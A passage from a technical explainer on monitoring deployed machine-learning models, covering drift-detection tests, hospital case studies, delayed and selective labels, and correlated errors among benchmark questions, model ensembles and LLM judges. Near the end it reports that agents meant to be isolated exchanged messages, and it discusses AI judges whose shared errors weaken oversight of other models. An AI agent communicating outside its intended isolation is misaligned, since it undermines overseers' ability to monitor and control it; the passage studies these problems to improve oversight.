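1. From labelled reference cases, compute an upper bound $U$ that is at least $R_S$ with probability $1-\delta_S$.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the deployment risk, using a confidence sequence that holds with probability $1-\delta_T$.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. This holds for any shift within the tolerance, even one that is obvious in the data.

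The test requires deployed cases to be independent, but their distribution may drift. The test then tracks the running risk, the average expected loss of all cases since deployment, so it is slow to detect a late change. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for the first 5,000 cases and 20% from then on. The running risk passes 15% only after another 5,000 cases, so a test that allows a 5-point increase is unlikely to raise an alarm before then.

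A team can detect late changes sooner by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ cases, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate of each test. To guarantee an average of at least 20,000 cases, the team needs to set $\delta$ to 1/20,000.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on damaged ones, with a tolerance of 10%. Of the kinds of damage tested, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the most harmless to a human. They also tested prediction sets for photographs, designed to contain the correct label 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered alarms.

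### How many labels an alarm needs

Suppose a team knows that its reference error rate is 10%, the tolerance is 5 points and the true error rate has risen to 20%. To raise an alarm, the lower bound has to exceed 15%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% bound that assumes only that the losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Its margin is $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, which falls to 5 points when

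$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{2\times0.05^2}\approx 599.$$

The team therefore needs about 600 labels if the observed error rate is exactly 20%. The observed rate will fall below 20% by chance about half of the time, so the team needs about 970 labels for an 80% probability of an alarm.

These numbers apply to a single check, made at a time fixed in advance. A team that checks repeatedly can divide the 5% among its checks, for example by giving the $k$-th check a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. The requirement then rises from 600 labels to about 1,900 if the team checks after every 100 labels, and to about 4,000 if it checks after every label.

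Confidence sequences avoid much of this increase in required labels because they account for successive checks sharing most of their data. The best ones also adapt to the variance of the losses, which Hoeffding's bound ignores. With an error rate of 20%, an approximate normal bound needs only about 170 labels at a fixed time. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that their betting-based bounds raised alarms earliest in simulations with i.i.d. deployment data. For drifting data, they use another variance-adaptive bound that does not require a constant risk.

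Uncertainty about the reference error rate can increase the number of labels needed even more. Suppose the team estimated the 10% rate from 1,000 reference cases and splits the 5% level equally between the two bounds. Hoeffding's margin for the reference risk is then 4.3 points, which leaves only 0.7 of the 5 points between the tolerated and the true error rate. The number of deployment labels needed at a fixed time rises to about 37,000. With 10,000 reference cases it is about 1,400, so labeling more cases before deployment can reduce the number needed afterwards by much more than the number added.

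The guarantee covers only the loss the team chose to track. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 9% for nine-tenths of patients but rises to 19% for the others, the overall rate is still 10%. A hospital that cares about the smaller group has to track that group's loss separately, and will collect labels for it only a tenth as fast as for all patients.

### Weights that absorb covariate shift

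Prinster and colleagues keep the conformal test martingale but change the hypothesis that it tests. Their method, WATCH, is meant to ignore mild covariate shifts and raise an alarm for shifts that it cannot correct. It replaces the ordinary conformal p-value with a weighted one,

$$p=\sum_i w_i\big[\mathbb 1\{v_i>v\}+u\,\mathbb 1\{v_i=v\}\big],$$

where $v$ is the new case's score, the $v_i$ are the scores of the calibration cases and the new case, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1 and are proportional to the density ratio, as in weighted conformal prediction. (High scores give low p-values here, the reverse of the earlier convention.)

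Suppose a model predicts how long patients stay in hospital. Half of the calibration patients are over 60, and the model's errors for them are all larger than its errors for younger patients. After deployment, 80% of patients are over 60, but the errors within each age group are as before. Older patients' unweighted p-values lie between 0 and 0.5, and younger patients' lie between 0.5 and 1. The average p-value across all patients therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and a gambler who bets on low p-values makes money. If the calibration patients are weighted so that older ones count for 80% of the total, older patients get p-values between 0 and 0.8 and younger patients get p-values between 0.8 and 1. The p-values are then uniform again.

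In this example, the average error has increased because there are more older patients. A risk tracker that follows the average error might therefore raise an alarm, but WATCH would not. WATCH treats a shift as harmless if reweighting the old data keeps the prediction intervals valid, even if they have to widen.

WATCH starts with an ordinary martingale on the model's errors and a second martingale on the inputs alone. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, uses it to estimate the weights, and stops adding new cases to the comparison pool. If the error martingale raises an alarm and the input martingale has not passed its threshold, WATCH attributes the alarm to concept shift. If the input martingale has passed its threshold, WATCH attributes the alarm to a covariate shift too severe to correct.

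This attribution can fail when both kinds of change occur together. At the flu clinic, the January rise in flu changes both the mix of symptoms and the probability of flu given the symptoms. The input martingale may react to the first change and the main martingale to the second. WATCH would then diagnose a severe covariate shift. Mistakes like this can affect the repair. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, Roschewitz and colleagues showed that confusing a covariate shift with a change in how common a disease is can lead to a recalibration that makes the model's probabilities worse.

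### WATCH in experiments

Prinster and colleagues first tested harmless shifts on datasets on medical spending, superconductors and bicycle hire. They changed the mix of inputs after 500 of 3,000 cases and repeated each experiment 200 times. The ordinary prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of outcomes after the shift, so no alarm was necessary, but the ordinary martingale raised alarms on all three datasets. WATCH avoided these alarms, and its intervals became narrower while keeping their coverage.

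On mildly damaged images of handwritten digits, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary martingale. On mildly damaged photographs, it averaged 12.2, compared with 34.3. It missed slightly more harmful shifts than the martingale in these two tests. On the most severely damaged photographs, it missed slightly fewer, and its average delay was 130 cases, compared with 170 for the martingale.

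For concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with a risk tracker, which used the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to track how often outcomes fell outside the prediction intervals. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, WATCH took an average of 176, 183 and 121 cases to detect the shift on the three datasets, while the risk tracker took 985, 685 and 514. One reason may be that WATCH uses the rank of every error, whereas the tracker records only whether an outcome was inside the interval. The gap was much smaller when both methods used versions designed to detect a change partway through a stream, with delays of 150, 145 and 104 cases for WATCH and 224, 163 and 107 for the tracker. The tolerance was zero in these experiments, so they don't show how the methods compare for a team that wants to ignore small increases in risk.

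WATCH's false-alarm guarantee depends on the estimated weights. WATCH tests the joint hypothesis that the distribution of labels given inputs is unchanged and that the estimated density ratio is accurate, so a poor estimate can cause an alarm even when that distribution hasn't changed. If the estimated weights become equal, as they did in Leong's experiments, WATCH uses ordinary p-values and could raise an alarm for a harmless shift.

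WATCH can detect severe covariate shift only if its estimated weights are wrong. If the weights were exact, the hypothesis it tests would remain true under a covariate shift of any size, and any alarm would be false. For a patient unlike anyone in the calibration data, exact weights would put almost all the weight on the patient's own score, so the p-value would be little more than the random number $u$ and the prediction interval would be uselessly wide. A team should therefore monitor interval width as well as the martingale.

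### Splitting the evidence into two parts

Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, separates changes in how common each label is from changes in what the inputs with each label look like. He calls the second kind "concept shift", meaning a change in $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs given labels, rather than in $p(y\mid x)$. This definition suits problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. For example, a winter rise in flu is a label shift, while a new strain with different symptoms is a concept shift.

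To test for concept shift in this sense, Vovk ranks each new case only among earlier cases with the same label. If $\alpha_i$ is the score of case $i$, the p-value is

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i:y_i=y_n,\ \alpha_i<\alpha_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i:y_i=y_n,\ \alpha_i=\alpha_n\}}{\#\{i:y_i=y_n\}},$$

with $\theta_n$ as before. If the inputs within each label are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform, even if the labels themselves follow a strong pattern. Vovk gives the example of handwritten English, where a "q" is almost always followed by a "u". The letters are far from independent, but the writer's versions of the same letter may well be exchangeable.

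A second martingale uses scores that are the same for all cases with the same label, so it can only bet on the labels. Vovk proves that, under exchangeability, the two sets of p-values are independent of each other if they use separate random numbers. The product of the two martingales is therefore a valid test of exchangeability, and

$$\log S_n=\log S_n^{\text{concept}}+\log S_n^{\text{label}}.$$

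Vovk tried this on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, in their original order. An earlier martingale had reached about $10^{18}$ on this dataset. The concept-shift part reached about $10^{10}$, mostly during the last 2,007 images, which had originally been a separate test set. The label-shift part alone ended higher than the earlier martingale, and the product was much higher still. (Vovk used the same random seed for both parts, which the proof does not allow, but he reports that the seed made little difference.)

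The split between evidence for concept shift and evidence for label shift depends on the choice of score. When Vovk changed the score to measure only the distance to the nearest image of the same digit, the evidence for concept shift became stronger and the evidence for label shift weaker. The two parts therefore measure the evidence obtained with a particular pair of bets, and their ratio does not show the proportion of each kind of shift.

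The distinction helps the team choose a repair. Under a pure label shift, the team can correct the model's probabilities using the new class frequencies. Vovk recommends retraining when the inputs for each label have changed, because the model's detection rates are then out of date. However, his method needs the true label of every case it tests.

### What hospital studies found

Hospitals have good reason to monitor their models. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a 2024 review, reports that a widely used sepsis-alert system had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changing mix of patients. Most of the detailed evidence about monitoring comes from replaying old records as if the model were in use.

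In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They applied an MMD test to a compressed version of each image together with the outputs of a classifier that predicted 14 findings. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, but the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed.

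The stable AUROC does not prove that the shift was harmless. It is an average over 14 listed findings, so it leaves out errors about a new disease that isn't on the list, and it can hide worse performance on one finding. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients, results for individual findings generally varied more than the averages did.

The MMD test also needed a lot of data. With 500 images, it did not detect even the largest increase in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it detected an increase of 40% but no smaller one. Its sensitivity varied between groups for reasons that Kore and colleagues could not explain. It raised an alarm after a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but only after a 30% increase in patients over 65.

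Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020 to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They compared the model's outputs with reference data using MMD, in some tests with a rolling 14-day window. MMD detected differences between age groups, between types of hospital and after changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. A switch to a more sensitive version of a third blood test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift. Nor did the pandemic as a whole, but the rolling window raised an alarm in April 2020, during the first wave.

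Some of the detected shifts were clearly harmful to particular groups. After the changes in blood tests, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and after one of those changes it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Whether moving a model from community to academic hospitals was harmful depends on which measure the hospital uses. For patients under 65, the AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many high-risk predictions are correct, fell by 0.26.

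Subasri and colleagues also updated the model whenever they detected a shift, and they report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. It is hard to believe that this was an ordinary improvement. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, which is close to guessing, although it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they list. They also chose the update interval and the alarm threshold by comparing results, so the gain at a new hospital would probably be smaller.

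In some studies, the model performs worse on the shifts that a monitor detects. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected changes in X-ray equipment manufacturer, patient age and department, and the model's AUROC was lower on all of these new test sets. Because all of these shifts were harmful, the results don't show how often the test would raise an alarm for a harmless one.

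Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, blur and rotation, and measured both alarms and errors. A monitor on the networks' internal summaries raised an alarm in 97% of cases and a monitor on the outputs in 52%. They then tried to use each signal to predict how much the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, would worsen under an unfamiliar kind of alteration. The change in the average predicted probabilities gave the smallest prediction error, while the summaries did no better than always predicting the average harm from the other alterations. For losses in AUROC, however, an MMD signal from the summaries worked best.

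These changes were made artificially to public images, and both classifiers had fallen short of the study's quality requirement. Two other networks that met their requirement gave similar results for the changes that the final layer ignores. The best signal therefore depends on what the hospital means by harm, which it has to decide before choosing a monitor.

### Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

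The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas remains valid when labels are delayed, since it can process them in batches when they arrive, but detection takes longer. If a hospital admits 40 patients a day and the test needs 600 labels, the hospital has to wait 15 days for enough patients and, if its model predicts two-week mortality, another 14 days for the last outcomes. As with loans, it should wait for the outcomes of all patients admitted on a given day before using any of them, because deaths become known before two-week survival does.

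Where labels are expensive, Kore and colleagues suggest using a label-free monitor to decide when to collect them. This saves money while the inputs are stable, but the monitor can miss concept shift, so the hospital should also label a small random sample at regular intervals.

When some cases are more likely to be labeled than others, the error rate among labeled cases can be far from the true rate. Suppose that in summer the flu clinic sends every patient the model flags for a laboratory test, but only a random tenth of the others. The model is wrong about 10.5% of all patients but about 43% of those tested, because most of its errors are healthy patients it flagged, all of whom are tested. If the clinic starts testing half of the unflagged patients, the apparent error rate falls to about 18%, although neither the model nor the patients have changed.

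If the clinic knows each patient's probability $\pi_i$ of being tested, it can correct for this with

$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{A_i}{\pi_i}\,\ell_i,$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had a test and 0 otherwise. Each tested patient without a flag then counts ten times, which brings the expected estimate back to 10.5%. The price is a much noisier estimate. The largest possible loss is now 10 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's margin becomes ten times as wide, and the 600 cases in the earlier calculation become about 60,000. A bound that adapts to the variance would need far fewer.

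The correction fails if doctors choose whom to test. Suppose they still test a tenth of the unflagged patients but pick those who look ill, and so find half of the flu cases the model missed. The formula would then estimate an error rate of 14.5%. Weighting can't help if some patients have no chance of being tested. The same is true of loan applicants whom a bank refuses.

### Predictions that change the outcome

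A prediction can also change the label. When a model predicts a high risk, doctors are more likely to give preventive treatment, which may keep the patient well. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call this problem confounding medical interventions.

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of nausea after surgery for 1,000 patients, and all of them receive a drug that halves the risk. About 150 patients feel sick instead of 300, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If a new anaesthetic then raises the untreated risk to 60%, about 300 of the treated patients will feel sick. The model will look perfectly calibrated, even though its prediction is now only half the untreated risk.

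Using only untreated patients removes the effect of the drug, but Feng and colleagues point out that these patients mostly have low predicted risks, so they provide little evidence about the model's high-risk predictions. Their outcomes are also misleading if doctors treat the sicker patients among those with the same prediction. Feng and colleagues warn that ignoring the treatments can raise the false-alarm rate, partly because doctors' trust in the model changes over time. They developed a CUSUM procedure with alarm limits that adjust as data arrive, and illustrated it on a calculator for postoperative nausea during the pandemic. They also used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model may delay the detection of a decline in its performance, since doctors then leave few high-risk patients untreated.

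Even a correct error rate doesn't show whether a model that triggers treatment helps patients. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) concludes that, without data from interventions, evaluations of such models on past records either estimate nothing meaningful, need strong assumptions or give only a best-case limit on the benefit.

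A hospital could get better data by hiding the prediction for a small random group of patients. Doctors would still treat some of them on their own judgement, so the outcomes would show the risk under ordinary care rather than the risk without treatment. For a model that warns of sepsis, the hospital may decide it can't justify withholding the warning.

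## Dependence between cases that share a cause

A model's errors can depend on one another when they share a cause, even if nothing changes over time. If one hospital's scanner produces blurred images, an X-ray classifier may make many errors there all year and few elsewhere. A language model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, and two copies of the same model usually fail on the same questions. The overall error rate may be right on average, but it is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent cases. A second model whose errors share the cause is also a poor check on the first.

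### Why one stream hides its shared cause

Suppose a hospital network uses the classifier at many sites. Each site has its own error rate $\theta$, which depends on its scanners and patients, and the errors at a site are independent given $\theta$. The errors on two cases from the same site are then correlated, like two tosses of the coin of unknown bias.

A tester who has only one site's log can't detect this correlation, because all the cases in it share one error rate $\theta$ and are i.i.d. given that rate, as in de Finetti's theorem. If the site's rate is 16%, about 16% of the logged cases are errors, in no particular order, so a permutation test or a conformal test martingale raises an alarm no more often than on i.i.d. data. More cases from the same site only make the estimate of its $\theta$ more precise, so the tester needs several sites to find out whether $\theta$ varies.

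### Comparing the spread across groups

If all sites have the same error rate and the errors are independent, the number of errors per site follows a binomial distribution. If the rates differ, the numbers spread out more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. For $k$ sites with $m$ cases each, $O_g$ errors at site $g$ and an overall error rate of $\hat p$, the tester computes

$$X^2=\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{(O_g-m\hat p)^2}{m\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

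which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom if there is no overdispersion.

If 20 sites have 50 cases each and the overall error rate is 10%, the average site has 5 errors and the binomial variance is $50\times0.1\times0.9=4.5$. If the observed error counts have a variance of 13.5 across sites, then $X^2=19\times13.5/4.5=57$ on 19 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

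The same numbers show how strong the dependence is. If any two cases from one site have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of a site's error count is

$$m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The observed variance is three times the binomial variance, so $1+49\rho=3$ and $\rho$ is about 0.04. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the factor in square brackets, which here is $1{,}000/3\approx333$. The standard error of the error rate rises from 0.95 to 1.64 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from ±1.9 to ±3.2 points.

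A correlation of 0.04 matters here because each case is correlated with the 49 others from its site, though it would be negligible between only two cases. Collecting more cases from the same 20 sites helps less and less, because the effective sample size can't exceed $20/\rho$, or 490. With 100 sites and ten cases from each, the same 1,000 cases would be worth about 730 independent ones.

The wider interval still describes only the average over sites. The standard deviation of $\theta$ between sites is $\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, or about 6 percentage points, so an error rate of 4% or 16% at the next hospital would not be unusual.

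A large $X^2$ does not show why the sites differ. One site may have older scanners, another may have sicker patients, and a third may store every image twice. If the tester has an estimated error probability for each case, she can use the calibration test for classifiers, with the sites as groups, to check whether the sites differ more than the known differences between their patients explain. If the expected counts are very small, she can instead use a permutation test that shuffles the site labels among the cases.

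The choice of groups also affects what a comparison can detect. A faulty software update that reaches every site on the same day raises all the error counts together, so comparing sites may show nothing unusual, but comparing weeks would reveal the increase.

### Questions about one passage

Benchmarks for language models often contain groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended a standard error from the social sciences that allows for this. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, $\bar s$ is the average score and $n$ is the number of questions, the clustered standard error is

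$$\Big(\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)\Big)^{1/2},$$

where SE is the usual standard error for independent questions. If a model tends to get whole passages right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. The groups can have different sizes, but they must be independent of one another.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column follows from dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

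| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / usual error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM, the same mathematics questions in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The two reading benchmarks differ greatly, so a tester can't guess the correction from the format of the questions.

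Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question many times then reduces the variance of the average score by at most two-thirds, so even unlimited answers to 1,000 questions give no more precision than one answer to each of 3,000 questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that researchers still mostly publish evaluation scores without error bars.

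### Different models that make the same mistake

Errors can also be correlated between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different architectures.

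Some questions are hard, and some have one especially tempting wrong answer, so these figures do not prove that the models have a common defect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two collections with a statistical model that gives every answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

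However, they had to estimate the difficulty of each question from the same models' answers. If all the models share a weakness, the affected questions look hard, and the analysis attributes the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests that predicted people's incomes. When they analysed the forests alone, the errors seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared once they added other types of model, for which different cases were difficult.

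Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any set of models, conditioning on some description of the questions makes the models' errors independent. In the extreme case, the description lists which models fail on each question. Similarly, in the hospital example, errors are independent given the site's $\theta$. Whether two models make independent errors therefore depends on what the analyst holds fixed. A user who combines several models' answers usually doesn't know which questions are hard, so the relevant correlation for her is the one before any adjustment for difficulty.

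*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 may come from events that nobody could have predicted. For example, two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make identical errors on every toss.

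The pairs in such comparisons aren't independent either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks. One unusual model affects 37 pairs, so they computed their intervals by resampling models instead of pairs. They measured how different two models' writing is by how little space is saved when their texts are compressed together. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning). The measure could help a team choose dissimilar models before it has any labels, though it can't replace measuring their errors.

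### Majority votes

Suppose many models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, a majority of nine would be wrong on only 2% of questions. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, and Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, allow for shared errors by giving model $j$ a score on each question,

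$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j.$$

Here all models share $U$, each model $j$ has its own $\xi_j$, and these variables are independent and standard normal. A model with error rate $\varepsilon$ is wrong when its score is below $\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Given $U$, the models' errors are i.i.d., so a very large majority is wrong whenever $U$ raises each model's error probability above one half. This happens when $\sqrt\rho\,U<\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)$. As the number of models grows, the majority's error rate therefore approaches

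$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt\rho}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\rho=0.6$, the limit is 14% no matter how many models vote. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers has a lower limit in this setting.

The value of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The correlation between the underlying scores, $\rho$, averaged about 0.6 between open models from different families. The correlation between the errors themselves is lower. The median $\rho$ between repeated answers from the same model was 1.00, so taking a majority of three such answers had almost no benefit.

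The formula for effective sample size also applies to votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.39)\approx2.2$ independent ones. The majority was right on 72% of items, while a simulation with independent votes that kept each model's error pattern predicted about 94%. The simulation accounted for each item's difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. Measuring difficulty this way avoids the circularity that Jo and colleagues describe, but people and models may find different items hard.

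*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. On almost every question at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares the majority with the best single model in both studies:

| Voters and task | Best single model | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models, MNLI sentences | 71.8% | 72.0% |
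| Kohli, nine models, SNLI sentences | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, nine models, AlphaNLI stories | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to majority voting, because a team without labels doesn't know which model is best. Weak models can also outvote a strong one even when their errors are only moderately correlated.

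Majority voting can still help when methods share only some of their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three ways of prompting a single model to classify speakers at council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote reached 87.7% accuracy, better than any of the three methods alone.

### Models that check other models

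Correlated errors do more damage when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly in about 92% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

Suppose a team uses one such judge to check another and investigates only when they disagree. If both have an error rate of 8% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% of pairs, so the check catches 92% of the first judge's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on

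$$0.08^2+0.56\times0.08\times0.92\approx4.8\%$$

of pairs, and the check catches only about 40% of the errors.

Adding weaker models to a group of judges made the group's errors less correlated but did not always make its majority vote more accurate. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. The majority of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger group was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number of judges describes the precision of their average error rate, so a team that wants accurate decisions has to measure the vote's accuracy directly.

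Hossain and colleagues also show how pooling votes can distort a comparison between two systems. Ten judges who each assess 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the ten votes on a pair depend on each other. In one set of simulated comparisons, a test that treated all votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as a single observation.

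A judge can also be too generous to models that resemble it, because it accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores for 39 models and found that all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge from another company may therefore not be independent of the model it grades. The team can check a judge by labelling a random sample of the answers it approved from each model.

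Shared errors also matter when separate organisations make the decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low can't count on another firm to correct the mistake.

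### Decisions that select the next data

Feedback makes later cases depend on earlier ones. Suppose two districts of a city have equal amounts of fraud, and every inspection finds one fraud. A program sends the next inspector to district A with probability $(a+1)/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of frauds found so far and $a$ is the number found in A. This is Laplace's rule, but here the prediction determines where the next fraud is found. If the first inspection is in A, the second will be there with probability 2/3.

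The early inspections have a permanent effect. In the long run, the share of frauds found in A settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a city where it settles at 80%, the program predicts that 80% of the next frauds found will be in A, and 80% of them are. Its predictions look calibrated, although half of all fraud is in B. A test of order can't reveal the problem either, because this process, known as a Pólya urn, produces an exchangeable sequence.

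If 20 such cities used the program, the overdispersion test would easily detect the dependence. After 50 inspections in each city, the number in A would have a variance of about 217 across cities, compared with 12.5 for independent tosses of a fair coin. But a tester who did not know that the districts were equal could attribute this spread to real differences between the cities.

A record of the inspections would settle the question, even in one city, because it would show that inspections find fraud just as often in B as in A. In practice, the program may also choose the most suspicious cases within each district, which makes these rates hard to compare. The city can avoid this by choosing a small share of inspections at random and using only those to estimate where fraud occurs. Similarly, to learn the default risk of applicants its model rejects, a bank would have to lend to a few of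 them at random.

### What to record

A team can test for shared causes only if its log links each case to them. The log should record the groups each case belongs to, such as its hospital, scanner, customer or source document, since the team may not know in advance which one matters. It should also record when the case occurred and when its label arrived, so that a tester can distinguish a problem at one site from one that affected many sites in the same week.

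For each prediction, the log should contain the exact model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) names shared seeds, shared prompts and preferences for particular answer letters as sources of dependence between questions. For example, if a model favours the letter A, its errors will tend to cluster on questions whose correct answer is another letter. The tester can look for this if the log also contains the order of the answer options.

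Shared context includes earlier messages, retrieved documents, stored memory and tools that several runs use. Teams should verify that supposedly separate runs are separate, because the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. If a model's decisions affect which cases enter the log, the team also needs to know why each case was selected and with what probability.

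A team can't tell from its logs how many errors a possible cause produces if that cause never varies, such as when every run uses the same prompt. The team could give a random tenth of cases a differently worded prompt and compare the error rates, or run both prompts on the same cases and count how many errors occur with both.
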